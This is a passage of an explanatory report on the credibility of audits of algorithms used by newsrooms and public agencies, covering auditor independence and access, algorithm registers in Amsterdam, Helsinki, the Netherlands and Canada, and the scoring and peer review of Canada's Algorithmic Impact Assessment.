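# Who can credibly audit AI used inside newsrooms and public agencies

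## What an audit of AI is, and what makes one credible

Public agencies use algorithms to check benefit claims and assess offenders, and news organisations use AI to write copy and answer readers' questions. Some of these systems are large language models, but many, particularly in government, are simple statistical formulas or fixed rules. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used an algorithm to build risk profiles of students when it verified their grants. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the algorithm as simple and rule-based. An auditor of such a system can ask whether the rules have any basis, whether they single out some groups more than others, and what staff did with the results.

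In one newsroom example, Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish-speaking audiences in the United States, runs a chatbot called Chat Migrante that draws on selected official sources and Factchequeado's own journalism. The chatbot's answers may be wrong or out of date, and an outside supplier built the software. According to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Factchequeado negotiated regular automated testing with the supplier and also runs its own evaluations every fortnight. But both testers have an interest in the result. The supplier is the technology arm of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita, and Factchequeado began as a collaboration with Maldita.

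### Audits, registers, self-assessments and complaints

In an audit, someone examines a system or its use against stated criteria and reports a finding. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that laws and policies use "audit" both for self-assessment and for rigorous review by independent bodies with access to the data. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more narrowly, requiring independence from the system's engineers and the aim of holding someone to account. The looser definition makes cases easier to compare, because one can ask how independent each audit was without first settling whether it counts as an audit.

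An audit's credibility depends as much on its criteria as on who conducts it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests replacing the question "Is there bias?" with a more specific one, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of American housing law. An auditor can answer the specific question, and the answer is useful because it can be shown to be wrong.

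An algorithm register, a public list in which agencies describe the algorithms they use, is a form of disclosure. Outsiders can learn from it that there is something to audit, but the agency writes the entries. City & State (2026) reported that New York's State Comptroller had drawn attention to New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a structured questionnaire or report on a system's likely harms, is usually a self-assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) explains that Canada requires one from federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law requires for high-risk processing of personal data, works in a similar way for privacy.

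An official handling a complaint starts from one person's grievance and checks whether an organisation treated that person properly. This can become an audit if the official goes on to examine the system behind the grievance. Complaints are a useful signal. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But they also cite evidence that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines. And a student selected for a check by a risk profile could complain about the profile only if they knew it existed.

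### Who does the examining

An internal auditor works for the organisation being audited, but not on the team that built the system. A hired auditor is an outside body that the organisation commissions. A fully external auditor has no contract with the organisation, and may be a journalist, an academic, a campaign group or a state auditor.

Writers use these names inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues class hired auditors as internal because they are under contract to the organisation they audit. Others call the same auditors "third party". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some companies describe even their own internal audit staff as "independent". Raji and colleagues argue that the arrangement matters more than the label. If the audited organisation picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has to do little afterwards, a third-party audit may work no differently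 from the organisation auditing itself.

Internal auditors can examine a system before anyone uses it, but their employer can suppress the results. Outside auditors can publish their findings freely, but they often cannot get access to the system and may face legal threats if they try. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. State auditors avoid much of these problems because they have public authority to examine agencies.

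Several kinds of body claim a role in holding public agencies and newsrooms to account. Cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki publish algorithm registers. Federal agencies in Canada complete algorithmic impact assessments. Hired auditors examined the grant checks made by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public agencies and makes recommendations, usually without power to enforce them. State auditors (national audit offices and inspectorates) can examine an agency without its consent, and Dutch ones have examined a probation algorithm. A press council, usually set up by the news industry, rules on complaints against a code of journalistic ethics. A readers' editor handles complaints within one news organisation and criticises its journalism. An arbitrator settles disputes under a contract, including one over Politico's AI tools.

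Newsrooms have no ready counterpart to the state auditor. Press freedom limits what the state may inspect, because an inspectorate that could demand a newspaper's software, drafts and logs could use that power to pressure a newspaper that was investigating the government. Sources also need protection, because if a reporter pastes a leaked document into an AI tool, an auditor who reads the tool's logs may be able to work out who leaked it. Even a trusted outsider may therefore have to accept less access to a newsroom than to a welfare office.

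EU lawmakers have also deferred to editors. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute that she has doubts about this exception because a journalist can easily leave the citations unopened. Readers cannot tell from the finished article whether anyone opened them.

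### Independence, access and effect

Three tests help in judging whether an audit deserves belief and whether it mattered.

An auditor is independent to the extent that the audited body does not control its appointment, pay, scope or right to publish. The best evidence on pay comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Compulsory rotation of auditors has a more mixed record, perhaps because a new auditor has to learn the client's affairs from scratch.

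Controlling an audit's scope and publication can damage its credibility as much as controlling the auditor's pay. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, set its scope, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that rules do not always require audit reports to be published. As a modest remedy, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that every audit state who selected and funded the auditor, and whether the auditor had earlier helped to develop or operate the system.

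None of this makes an auditor competent. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, complains in its discussion paper *Algorithmic audit* that auditors can enter the market without any check on their quality, and that specific standards are lacking outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation.

Access is what the auditor may see. It rises in four steps, and each tends to expose a different sort of fault.

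1. **Published outputs.** Anyone can check an article or a chatbot's answer for factual errors. Large numbers of outputs also show patterns. James Fletcher, who leads on responsible AI at the BBC, told the Reuters Institute that one translated text cannot show a bias towards male pronouns, whereas 10,000 can. An agency's decisions about individuals are mostly private, so this step rarely gets an auditor far in government.

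2. **Documents and interviews.** These can expose a missing legal basis, absent safeguards or confusion over who is responsible. The auditor depends, however, on what the organisation hands over. Raji and colleagues describe a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews in advance.

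3. **Code, parameters and case data.** Here an auditor can find a mistake in a formula, an outdated weight, or a higher error rate for one group than for another. Code alone is not enough. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found evidence in the social network's published code that particular mechanisms existed, but could not establish which of them were active, because the company had left out the ranking models and the settings of the live system.

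4. **Running or simulating the system.** The auditor changes an input and watches whether the outcome changes. This can catch a system that behaves differently from its description. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, cite a test of TikTok in which the app gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

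Few organisations give independent researchers the data they need. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* concludes that low access prevents some audits and limits the impact of others.

Deeper access to a model is not always more valuable, however. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Across 1,650 small models, extra queries and computing power improved the estimate more than deeper access to the internals did. But access to the internals was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect a developer who reported the model's response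 to a different input from the one the auditor had asked about.

These models were artificial, but they are more like the simple models agencies use than like a chatbot. If the result carries over, good case data may be enough to find discrimination when an agency is honest, but far from enough when it doctors the evidence.

DUO's rules stayed the same until somebody changed them, but a language model on a supplier's servers can change without its users doing anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that a fairness audit of such a model can go out of date. Constant checks within the organisation would keep the evidence up to date, but they would be somewhat less independent, because whoever monitors the system there can also alter it.

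The remaining test is effect, meaning a documented change after a finding. An organisation may correct, pause or end a system, or repay money, or a legislature may amend a law. A change that follows an audit was not necessarily caused by it. HireVue stopped using facial analysis after ORCAA's audit, but Birhane and colleagues report that the company announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

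### Whether AI audits lead to change

In 2022, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, nearly all of them American and outside AI, in areas such as organic food, nursing homes and company accounts. They recorded how each scheme chose its targets, who picked and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, what qualifications the auditor needed, and what had to happen afterwards. Every scheme gave auditors some route to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI mostly lacked. Every scheme in which the audited party chose and paid a third-party auditor also required the auditor to be accredited. Work described as AI auditing lacked most of these arrangements, so on this evidence one would expect disappointing results.

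Birhane and colleagues looked at what AI audits achieved. They collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, and examined selected law firms, consultancies, news outlets, campaign groups and government bodies. Only some of the audits led to accountability. Among academic audits of particular products, models or algorithms, only 14 percent of abstracts used the word "accountability", and the impact was often unclear.

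Journalists had the best record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American non-profit newsrooms, contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements, and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants. No one has yet shown that audits of newsrooms work as well. Campaigners also had successes, such as when the legal group Foxglove helped to reverse the use of an algorithm to grade British school-leavers. Birhane and colleagues found little clear impact from audits by consultancies.

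The ranking calls for some caution because they chose ProPublica and The Markup for their prominence, and prominent outlets are those whose investigations have already had consequences. Nobody counted the investigations that led nowhere. Their observation that the successful audits all had a named target and a specific demand is more persuasive. They judged that such choices could matter more than whether the auditor was internal or external.

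Researchers can now study audits required by law, which barely existed in 2022. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly "bias audit". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 of them on the websites of 31 organisations, after hundreds of hours of searching. The researchers could find audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8, the level below which American regulators generally suspect discrimination.

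In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio fell below 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply. Even the good ratios are uncertain, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data had belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, the share was 28 percent. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator.

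Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement by the city. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller, a state auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The responsible agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells audits under the law, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, and the agency's promise does not show that enforcement has improved. Still, the Comptroller's report drew a clearer response from the city than 116 audits by hired firms.

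Europe's first compulsory platform audits look little better. Solarova and colleagues found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the late 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The hired firms had followed a standard rooted in financial auditing, which checks whether controls exist and work at a given moment. Such checks suit financial records better than a recommendation system that responds to each user.

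A case from criminal justice is more troubling because a weak audit there can itself do harm. American forensic laboratories use software to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect, and they must test it before using it in casework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five laboratories' reports with the standard for such tests. All five reports could pass as compliant, but none limited the software's use in response to the errors it had made, although the standard's developers had wanted such limits. Laboratories cite compliance with this standard when they ask judges to admit the software's results. Five reports are a small sample, and published reports cannot show what laboratories or platforms changed in private.

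Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least partial evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases; those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the difference, and the coding probably widens it. In borderline cases he recorded "partial access" if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, but such claims are also a feature of strong cases. The figures fit the view that access matters, but they cannot show how many of the ten challengers who lost without evidence would have won with it.

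Winning a dispute over AI may not bring lasting change. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 disputes in which workers, campaigners, regulators and others made demands of the organisations behind AI systems. Success was often partial or reversible, and they advise challengers to treat getting a promised change carried out as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Some organisations never reach that stage. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has not complied with fines under EU data protection law, and it has no establishment or assets in the EU for regulators to go after.

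## Algorithm registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and beyond

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened a public register of the AI systems it used. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reported that the two cities had worked together and that the registers were probably the first of their kind. Helsinki first listed chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking, and a system that moves library stock between branches. Amsterdam's first entries included its parking checks and a program that sorts residents' reports of problems in the city.

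Both cities defined AI broadly. According to The Batch's *Transparency for smart cities*, Amsterdam counted software that uses ordinary statistics to give advice or make decisions, and Helsinki listed some programs that residents might think of as AI but experts would not. This was sensible, since a crude rule can harm a resident as much as a neural network can. But departments did not have to register anything. Amsterdam's head of public technology, Aik van Eemeren, promised that the register would eventually cover all the city's algorithms. The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* reported this promise and judged that both registers needed far more detail before they could improve public understanding.

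### What goes into an entry, and who checks it

An entry in Helsinki's register opens with an overview of the system and lists the responsible department, the outside suppliers and a contact. Further sections cover the data, how the system processes it, non-discrimination, human oversight and risk management. The City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* invites residents to send feedback but describes no check on the entries by anyone outside the city.

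Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch national one on 1 January 2025. The national form has similar fields, plus others for the legal basis, the system's status (in development, in use or out of use) and any impact assessments. Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, reported that agencies at that time filled in a spreadsheet and sent it to a team at the interior ministry, which looked it over and published the entry.

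The team could not verify that a description was true. It could catch obvious mistakes, but it missed some of those too. In one published entry, an agency answered "false" when asked whether its algorithm used the population register, then explained in the next field that it did. Janssen also pointed out the harder problem that if an agency writes that a member of staff always reviews the algorithm's results, readers cannot tell whether that person ever disagrees with the algorithm.

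### A chatbot and a parking camera

International House Helsinki, a city service for newcomers, runs a chatbot called Into. According to the City of Helsinki's *International House Helsinki Chatbot Into*, experts wrote the answers and dialogue paths in advance, and IBM software uses machine learning to interpret the questions. The city acknowledges in the entry that the chatbot works only in English and does not correct spelling mistakes, which may hold back people who are not native speakers. That is a serious limitation for a service aimed at people who have just moved from abroad.

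Anyone can also test the chatbot by typing the same question with and without a mistake, comparing the replies, and checking both against official information. Outsiders can run the system, which is the highest level of access, because the chatbot is public. They need the register entry only for ideas about what to test.

Outsiders cannot check some other claims. The city measures the share of questions that the chatbot answers correctly, but it gives no figure and does not explain who decides what counts as correct. It also drew training and test questions from the same collection of sample questions, and a reader cannot tell whether the two sets overlapped. If they did, the score would overstate the chatbot's accuracy. The city deletes the conversation logs 30 days after analysing them and acting on the results, so an auditor who arrived later would find little more than summary statistics.

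The entry has no date, either, and neither does the one for the library system, in which the city describes software introduced in May 2019 as still being deployed. That entry, City of Helsinki's *Intelligent material management system*, covers risk in one sentence, which rates it as low. This is probably right for software that decides which branch gets which book. But the algorithm belongs to the supplier, Lyngsoe Systems, and the city gives only its name and general purpose.

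Amsterdam's parking checks affect people more directly. The city describes them in the Dutch Algorithm Register under *Tax enforcement*, an entry it last changed on 13 July 2026. Cars with cameras drive past more than 190,000 parking spaces. Software finds each number plate, reads the characters and blurs any bystanders. It then sends the number to a national database, where a fixed check establishes whether the driver has paid or holds a permit. If not, an employee of the city's parking contractor checks the photographs for signs that the driver was loading or waiting at a traffic light, and confirms that the software read the plate correctly. In doubtful cases an inspector goes to the spot. The city's tax office then issues the fine.

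A driver who is fined can test that one decision, because the city shows the photographs on a website and allows six weeks for an objection. The whole system is harder to test, because the city does not disclose how often the software misreads plates, how often staff overrule it, or how many objections succeed. The city left the "Considerations" field blank. It calls the risk low, and the main risk it describes is a misread plate that the inspector also misses.

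The Dutch data protection authority identified a different risk. For Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study of such "scan cars" across the country, it questioned ten municipalities and spoke to suppliers and ombudsmen. It found that the software usually reads plates accurately, but that a passing camera misses things such as a driver unloading a van or a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen. The employee who reviews the case from an office sees the same incomplete pictures. An auditor who tested only the risk in Amsterdam's entry might therefore find almost nothing wrong.

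The authority also showed how a choice of measure can hide errors. On average, 1,000 scans led to 11 fines and 2 objections, of which 1 succeeded. The authority then supposed that, for each successful objector, another driver paid a wrong fine without objecting. That makes 2 errors in 1,000 scans, a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, which looks excellent. A driver who has just received a fine will care more about the false discovery rate:

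false discovery rate = wrong fines ÷ all fines

On the same figures, this is 2 in 11, or 18 percent. The number of people who pay without objecting is a guess, but the successful objections alone are 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The authority's headline estimate is that more than 10 percent of the 3 to 5 million fines a year are wrong.

These are national figures, and Amsterdam may do better, since only a limited number of municipalities still send an inspector to the spot, but a reader can't find out from the register. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Scan car license plate recognition*, another municipality makes an admission which an auditor could use, that it buys the service and has no substantive knowledge of how the algorithms work. It rates the risk as zero because a person reviews the results.

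### The Dutch national register

The Dutch government set up its national register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities discriminated against families and wrongly demanded large sums from them. By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 entries, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). The Dutch Algorithm Register listed 1,432 entries in May, and the interior ministry wants 1,600 by the end of the year.

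The number of entries in the register is a poor guide to coverage, because nobody knows how many algorithms there are to register. In 2024, state auditors found only 5 percent of central government's AI systems in the register, and the probation algorithm OxRec was also missing. More recently, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found at least 15 municipalities using scan cars when it searched the register, and at least 40 when it searched news reports and other public sources. It had written to the municipalities in its study about their scan cars in December 2024. A year later, five of them had still not registered the system, although they had described it to the regulator in some detail.

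Registration was voluntary when Janssen studied the register in 2023. Janssen expected it to become a legal duty within a year or two, but that seems not to have happened by April 2026. In its scan car study, the data protection authority treated the AI Act and data protection law as compulsory for municipalities, but dealt with the register separately, as a matter of transparency. It called on municipalities to register quickly and announced that it would check all of them on 1 July.

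Article 49 of the EU's AI Act provides for a narrower register at European level. Public authorities are to record in an EU database their use of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act. Police, migration and border systems go in a section closed to the public. The database would not replace the Dutch register, which also holds simple rules and low-risk tools. Municipalities may or may not have to register their use of scan cars in the EU database. The data protection authority advises them to check each use separately, since a car that checks parking payments could become part of a high-risk system if the police used it to identify suspects.

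According to Janssen's thesis, agencies had filled in only 15 percent of "typed" fields correctly, on average. These fields should hold a particular kind of value, such as a date. Janssen tested four of them when the register held about 160 entries.

| Field | Share filled in correctly, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Date | 10% |
| Web address | 9% |
| Email address | 22% |
| Type of algorithm | 24% |

The result sounds worse than it is, because blanks appear to have counted as errors. Agencies had left the web address empty in 89 percent of entries, so no more than 11 percent could have passed. About three-quarters of the addresses agencies entered were correct, even though any extra words in the field counted as an error. Janssen found more missing information than false information. Across all fields, 55 percent were blank, although the thesis did not separate required fields from optional ones. Only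 a third of the longer texts were easy enough for an average reader.

One improvement is that agencies now describe a system's status with fixed labels, whereas in 2023 they could write anything. But important gaps remain. In the spring of 2026, the *Municipality of Amsterdam* page of the Dutch Algorithm Register listed software that compares faces to catch people who register under someone else's identity. Amsterdam classed it as "impactful" and in use, but left the field for impact assessments empty. The city may never have made an assessment, or may have made one and not entered it. The ministry has asked the government's internal audit service to examine how consistently public bodies complete their entries. If the service also examines whether the entries are accurate, this would be the first check on the register by professional auditors.

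### Canada's first federal register

Other governments have followed. Kela (2026), Finland's benefits agency, published its own register in February. The UK keeps records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa recommends the uniform layout of the UK records as a model for Canada and mentions official lists in Norway, France and the United States.

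Canada's federal government published its first AI register on 28 November 2025. It covers 42 institutions and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The departments validated their own data. Scassa calls the register a rough first version, meant to start a conversation.

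For *Bureaucratic Silences*, four researchers at the University of Toronto analysed all 409 systems in the register. They first tallied features such as who uses each system, who built it and whether it draws on personal information. One of them then coded the written descriptions, using a framework that divides the use of algorithms in government into the algorithm itself, the procedures around it and the judgment of staff. All four settled doubtful cases together. They treated omissions as findings, so a description that didn't mention possible errors counted as evidence.

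They found that agencies had designed 86 percent of the systems for their own employees. Systems that employees use can still affect people outside the agency. One highlights details for officials who decide whether an employer may hire foreign workers. Another, at the border agency, flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register, and the agency discloses almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

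That entry is typical. Agencies described what their software could do and how much time it would save, but seldom explained how staff learn to use it, how it fails, or what a person does with the output. They did not specify the data used for 24 percent of systems, and few entries had a completed impact assessment. Most of the more than 200 federal bodies are absent. Chinook, a widely criticized tool that the immigration department uses to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, is also missing. The department may have listed it under another name, but a rejected applicant who searched for Chinook would find nothing.

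It is unclear how much blame the agencies deserve. The form had no field for staff training or human oversight, so the missing information does not show that officials were evasive. The researchers' coding also required interpretation, and they did not measure how often two coders would agree. Their evidence is strong on the contents of the register, but it cannot show how carefully border officers treat a flag.

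In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada had promised that the register would also include how each model was trained, what quality checks were in place, and how the agency looked for bias. Scassa's description of the 23 data categories contains none of these. The government had chosen to measure its progress by its engagement with interested parties, and in June 2026 it recorded the commitment as complete. Its evidence was a public consultation, held between January and March, on what the next version of the register should contain.

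### Whether anyone follows up an entry

Defenders of registers do not usually claim that publication is enough. Suzie Kewal, who is responsible for algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, told Digital Government that a register gives regulators a starting point for judging whether an agency works carefully. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, added that openness pushes an organisation to keep examining its own algorithms. Scassa expects journalists, lawyers and researchers to be among the users. Even a poor entry is of some use to them, since it gives them the name of a system and a department to write to.

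Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, did more or less what the defenders have in mind when it studied the ten largest Dutch municipalities. It went through the national register, other public documents and news reports, and used freedom of information law to request the algorithms' impact assessments (Bits of Freedom, 2025). Eight of the ten municipalities missed the legal deadline for a decision. The group concluded that municipalities give the public too little information about their algorithms. The register probably helped the group decide what to ask for, but it still had to file legal requests for the documents an auditor would want, and mostly got them late.

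Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened its scan car inquiry because of years of press reports about problems in several municipalities and many successful objections by drivers, rather than the register. The register mainly showed which municipalities were missing from it. In 2025, after the authority had sent out its questions, a few municipalities stopped demanding payment while an objection was pending. The authority does not claim credit for this change, and nothing connects the change to a register entry.

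Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a register entry by itself led an agency to correct or abandon a system. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, a welfare algorithm, is marked "out of use", but this only records what the city had already decided. The lack of cases does not prove that registers are useless, because a lawyer or reporter who got a first lead from one might never mention it. Audits that could have followed up the entries are also scarce. Only one municipality in the scan car study reported an internal and an external audit of the system.

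Drivers may not know that there is a register entry to look up. When the data protection authority questioned the municipalities in January 2025, nine described their parking fines in enough detail to compare. None of the nine mentioned the scan car in its fines, although one large city planned to start. The authority suggests that each fine should explain the technology's role and refer the driver to a fuller description, which a decent register entry would already provide.

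## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, requires a federal department to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses software to help decide anyone's case. This is more demanding than a register entry, which an agency can fill in long after it has started using a system. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers produce a score. The score places the system in one of four levels, which determine the safeguards the department must add. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets rules for federal administration, issued the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire.

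Each department assesses its own systems, but any system at Level II or above also needs a review by a qualified expert.

### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision about a visa, a benefit or a government job. About 97 institutions must comply, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision, as long as it gives the officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. It need not involve AI. Software that applies rules officials wrote from their own experience can count, but software that applies an age limit taken straight from a regulation does not.

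The directive has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to national security systems or to the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under the law that created it. It also doesn't apply to systems a department developed or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified them since.

### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department has done to manage that risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, lists the maximum score for each area.

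| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The answers to the risk questions add up to the raw score. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which in practice means 62 of the 77, may then take 15 percent off:

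final score = raw score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum

final score = raw score, otherwise

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I ("little to no impact") covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II ("moderate") covers 26 to 50 percent, Level III ("high") covers 51 to 75 percent, and Level IV ("very high") covers 76 percent and above.

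A system with a raw score of 93, or 55 percent of the maximum, falls in Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, the system stays at that level. With 62, the final score is 93 × 0.85 = 79, or 47 percent, and the system moves down to Level II. The same reduction moves any system with a raw score between 51 and about 58 percent from Level III to Level II. It can also move systems between 76 and 88 percent from Level IV to Level III, and those between 26 and 29 percent from Level II to Level I.

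The deduction gives departments a reason to build in an audit trail or test their data for bias, and a system with these safeguards is probably less dangerous. But the department supplies the mitigation answers as well as the risk answers, so it can reduce the oversight it gets by reporting its own good conduct. A department that consulted nobody could still reach 62 points on safeguards alone.

The weights are also a little odd, because questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 of 169 points, or 36 percent, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows that the level describes the project as a whole and is a poor measure of how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

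Departments that don't know the answer to a question have to pick the option with the lowest score, so they earn no credit on mitigation questions for safeguards they can't confirm. The rule is lenient on risk questions, though, because a department that has never looked into a risk scores the same as one that has looked and found little.

Departments can also see how their answers affect the result, because the online form displays a running score and level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites them to use the form as many times as they need. A team can use this feedback to find a safer design, but it can also find out which answer to change to lower the score without changing the design.

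Scores from different years are hard to compare without knowing which version of the tool each team used. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that officials have adjusted the scoring over the years. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for prioritising recalculations of employment insurance claims scored 27 points and was rated Level II. The same score would be 16 percent of today's maximum, well within Level I.

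### What each level requires

The duties below come from the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
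| Explanation | General, published online | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

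The deduction moves the system with 93 points from Level III to Level II, which removes three duties. At Level III, a person would have to make each final decision, staff would have to take a course, and the department's most senior official would have to approve the system.

At every level, the department must test for bias, monitor results, consult its lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. If it buys software, it must also make sure the government keeps the right to test the product and to let outsiders audit it. That right could matter a great deal to a later auditor, because suppliers often refuse such access, citing trade secrecy.

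### Peer review

The department that wants to use the system chooses the reviewer, sets the terms of the review and pays any fee. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) identifies payment, earlier work on the system and ties to the department as possible conflicts of interest, but leaves the department to decide whether it has dealt with them. That is a weak safeguard, given how payment affected the environmental auditors in the trial that Raji and colleagues cite.

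Reviewers' access to the system may be better than their independence. The Secretariat suggests that departments give reviewers the source code, the system's design, the results of bias tests and, where possible, the model itself. Departments may have to remove personal details from the data first. Reviewers check the department's answers and evidence but don't have to reproduce its results. A reviewer who receives only documents has to trust the department's account of how the software behaves.

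Before it launches the system, the department must publish either the full review or a plain-language summary, which it writes itself in consultation with the reviewer. The reviewer must keep the process confidential, so they would find it hard to object publicly to a summary that was too flattering.

Until 2023, departments did not have to publish anything about a review or finish it by a set time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that amendments that year required them to publish both the assessment and the review's findings before launch. The 2025 guide to running a review asks for reviewers with at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work, and for a written declaration of conflicts of interest. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. Reviewers should first check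 that the impact level is right, and if they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The senior official in charge of the programme should see the report and the department's response before launch.

These rules are sensible, although much of the guide is advice. The department is encouraged but not required to publish its response, and without it readers cannot tell which recommendations the department rejected. The rules also leave a gap at Level I, the lowest level, where systems need no peer review. If a department wrongly scores a system at that level, nobody outside has a duty to check the answers.

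### The visa assessment

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad and automatically approve the eligibility of some routine applicants. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment and the expert review of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

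The department put the system at Level II. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the software can approve but never refuse. Officers make every refusal, and the department does not tell them what rules the software used. This is a real safeguard because it keeps officers from simply copying the software's analysis.

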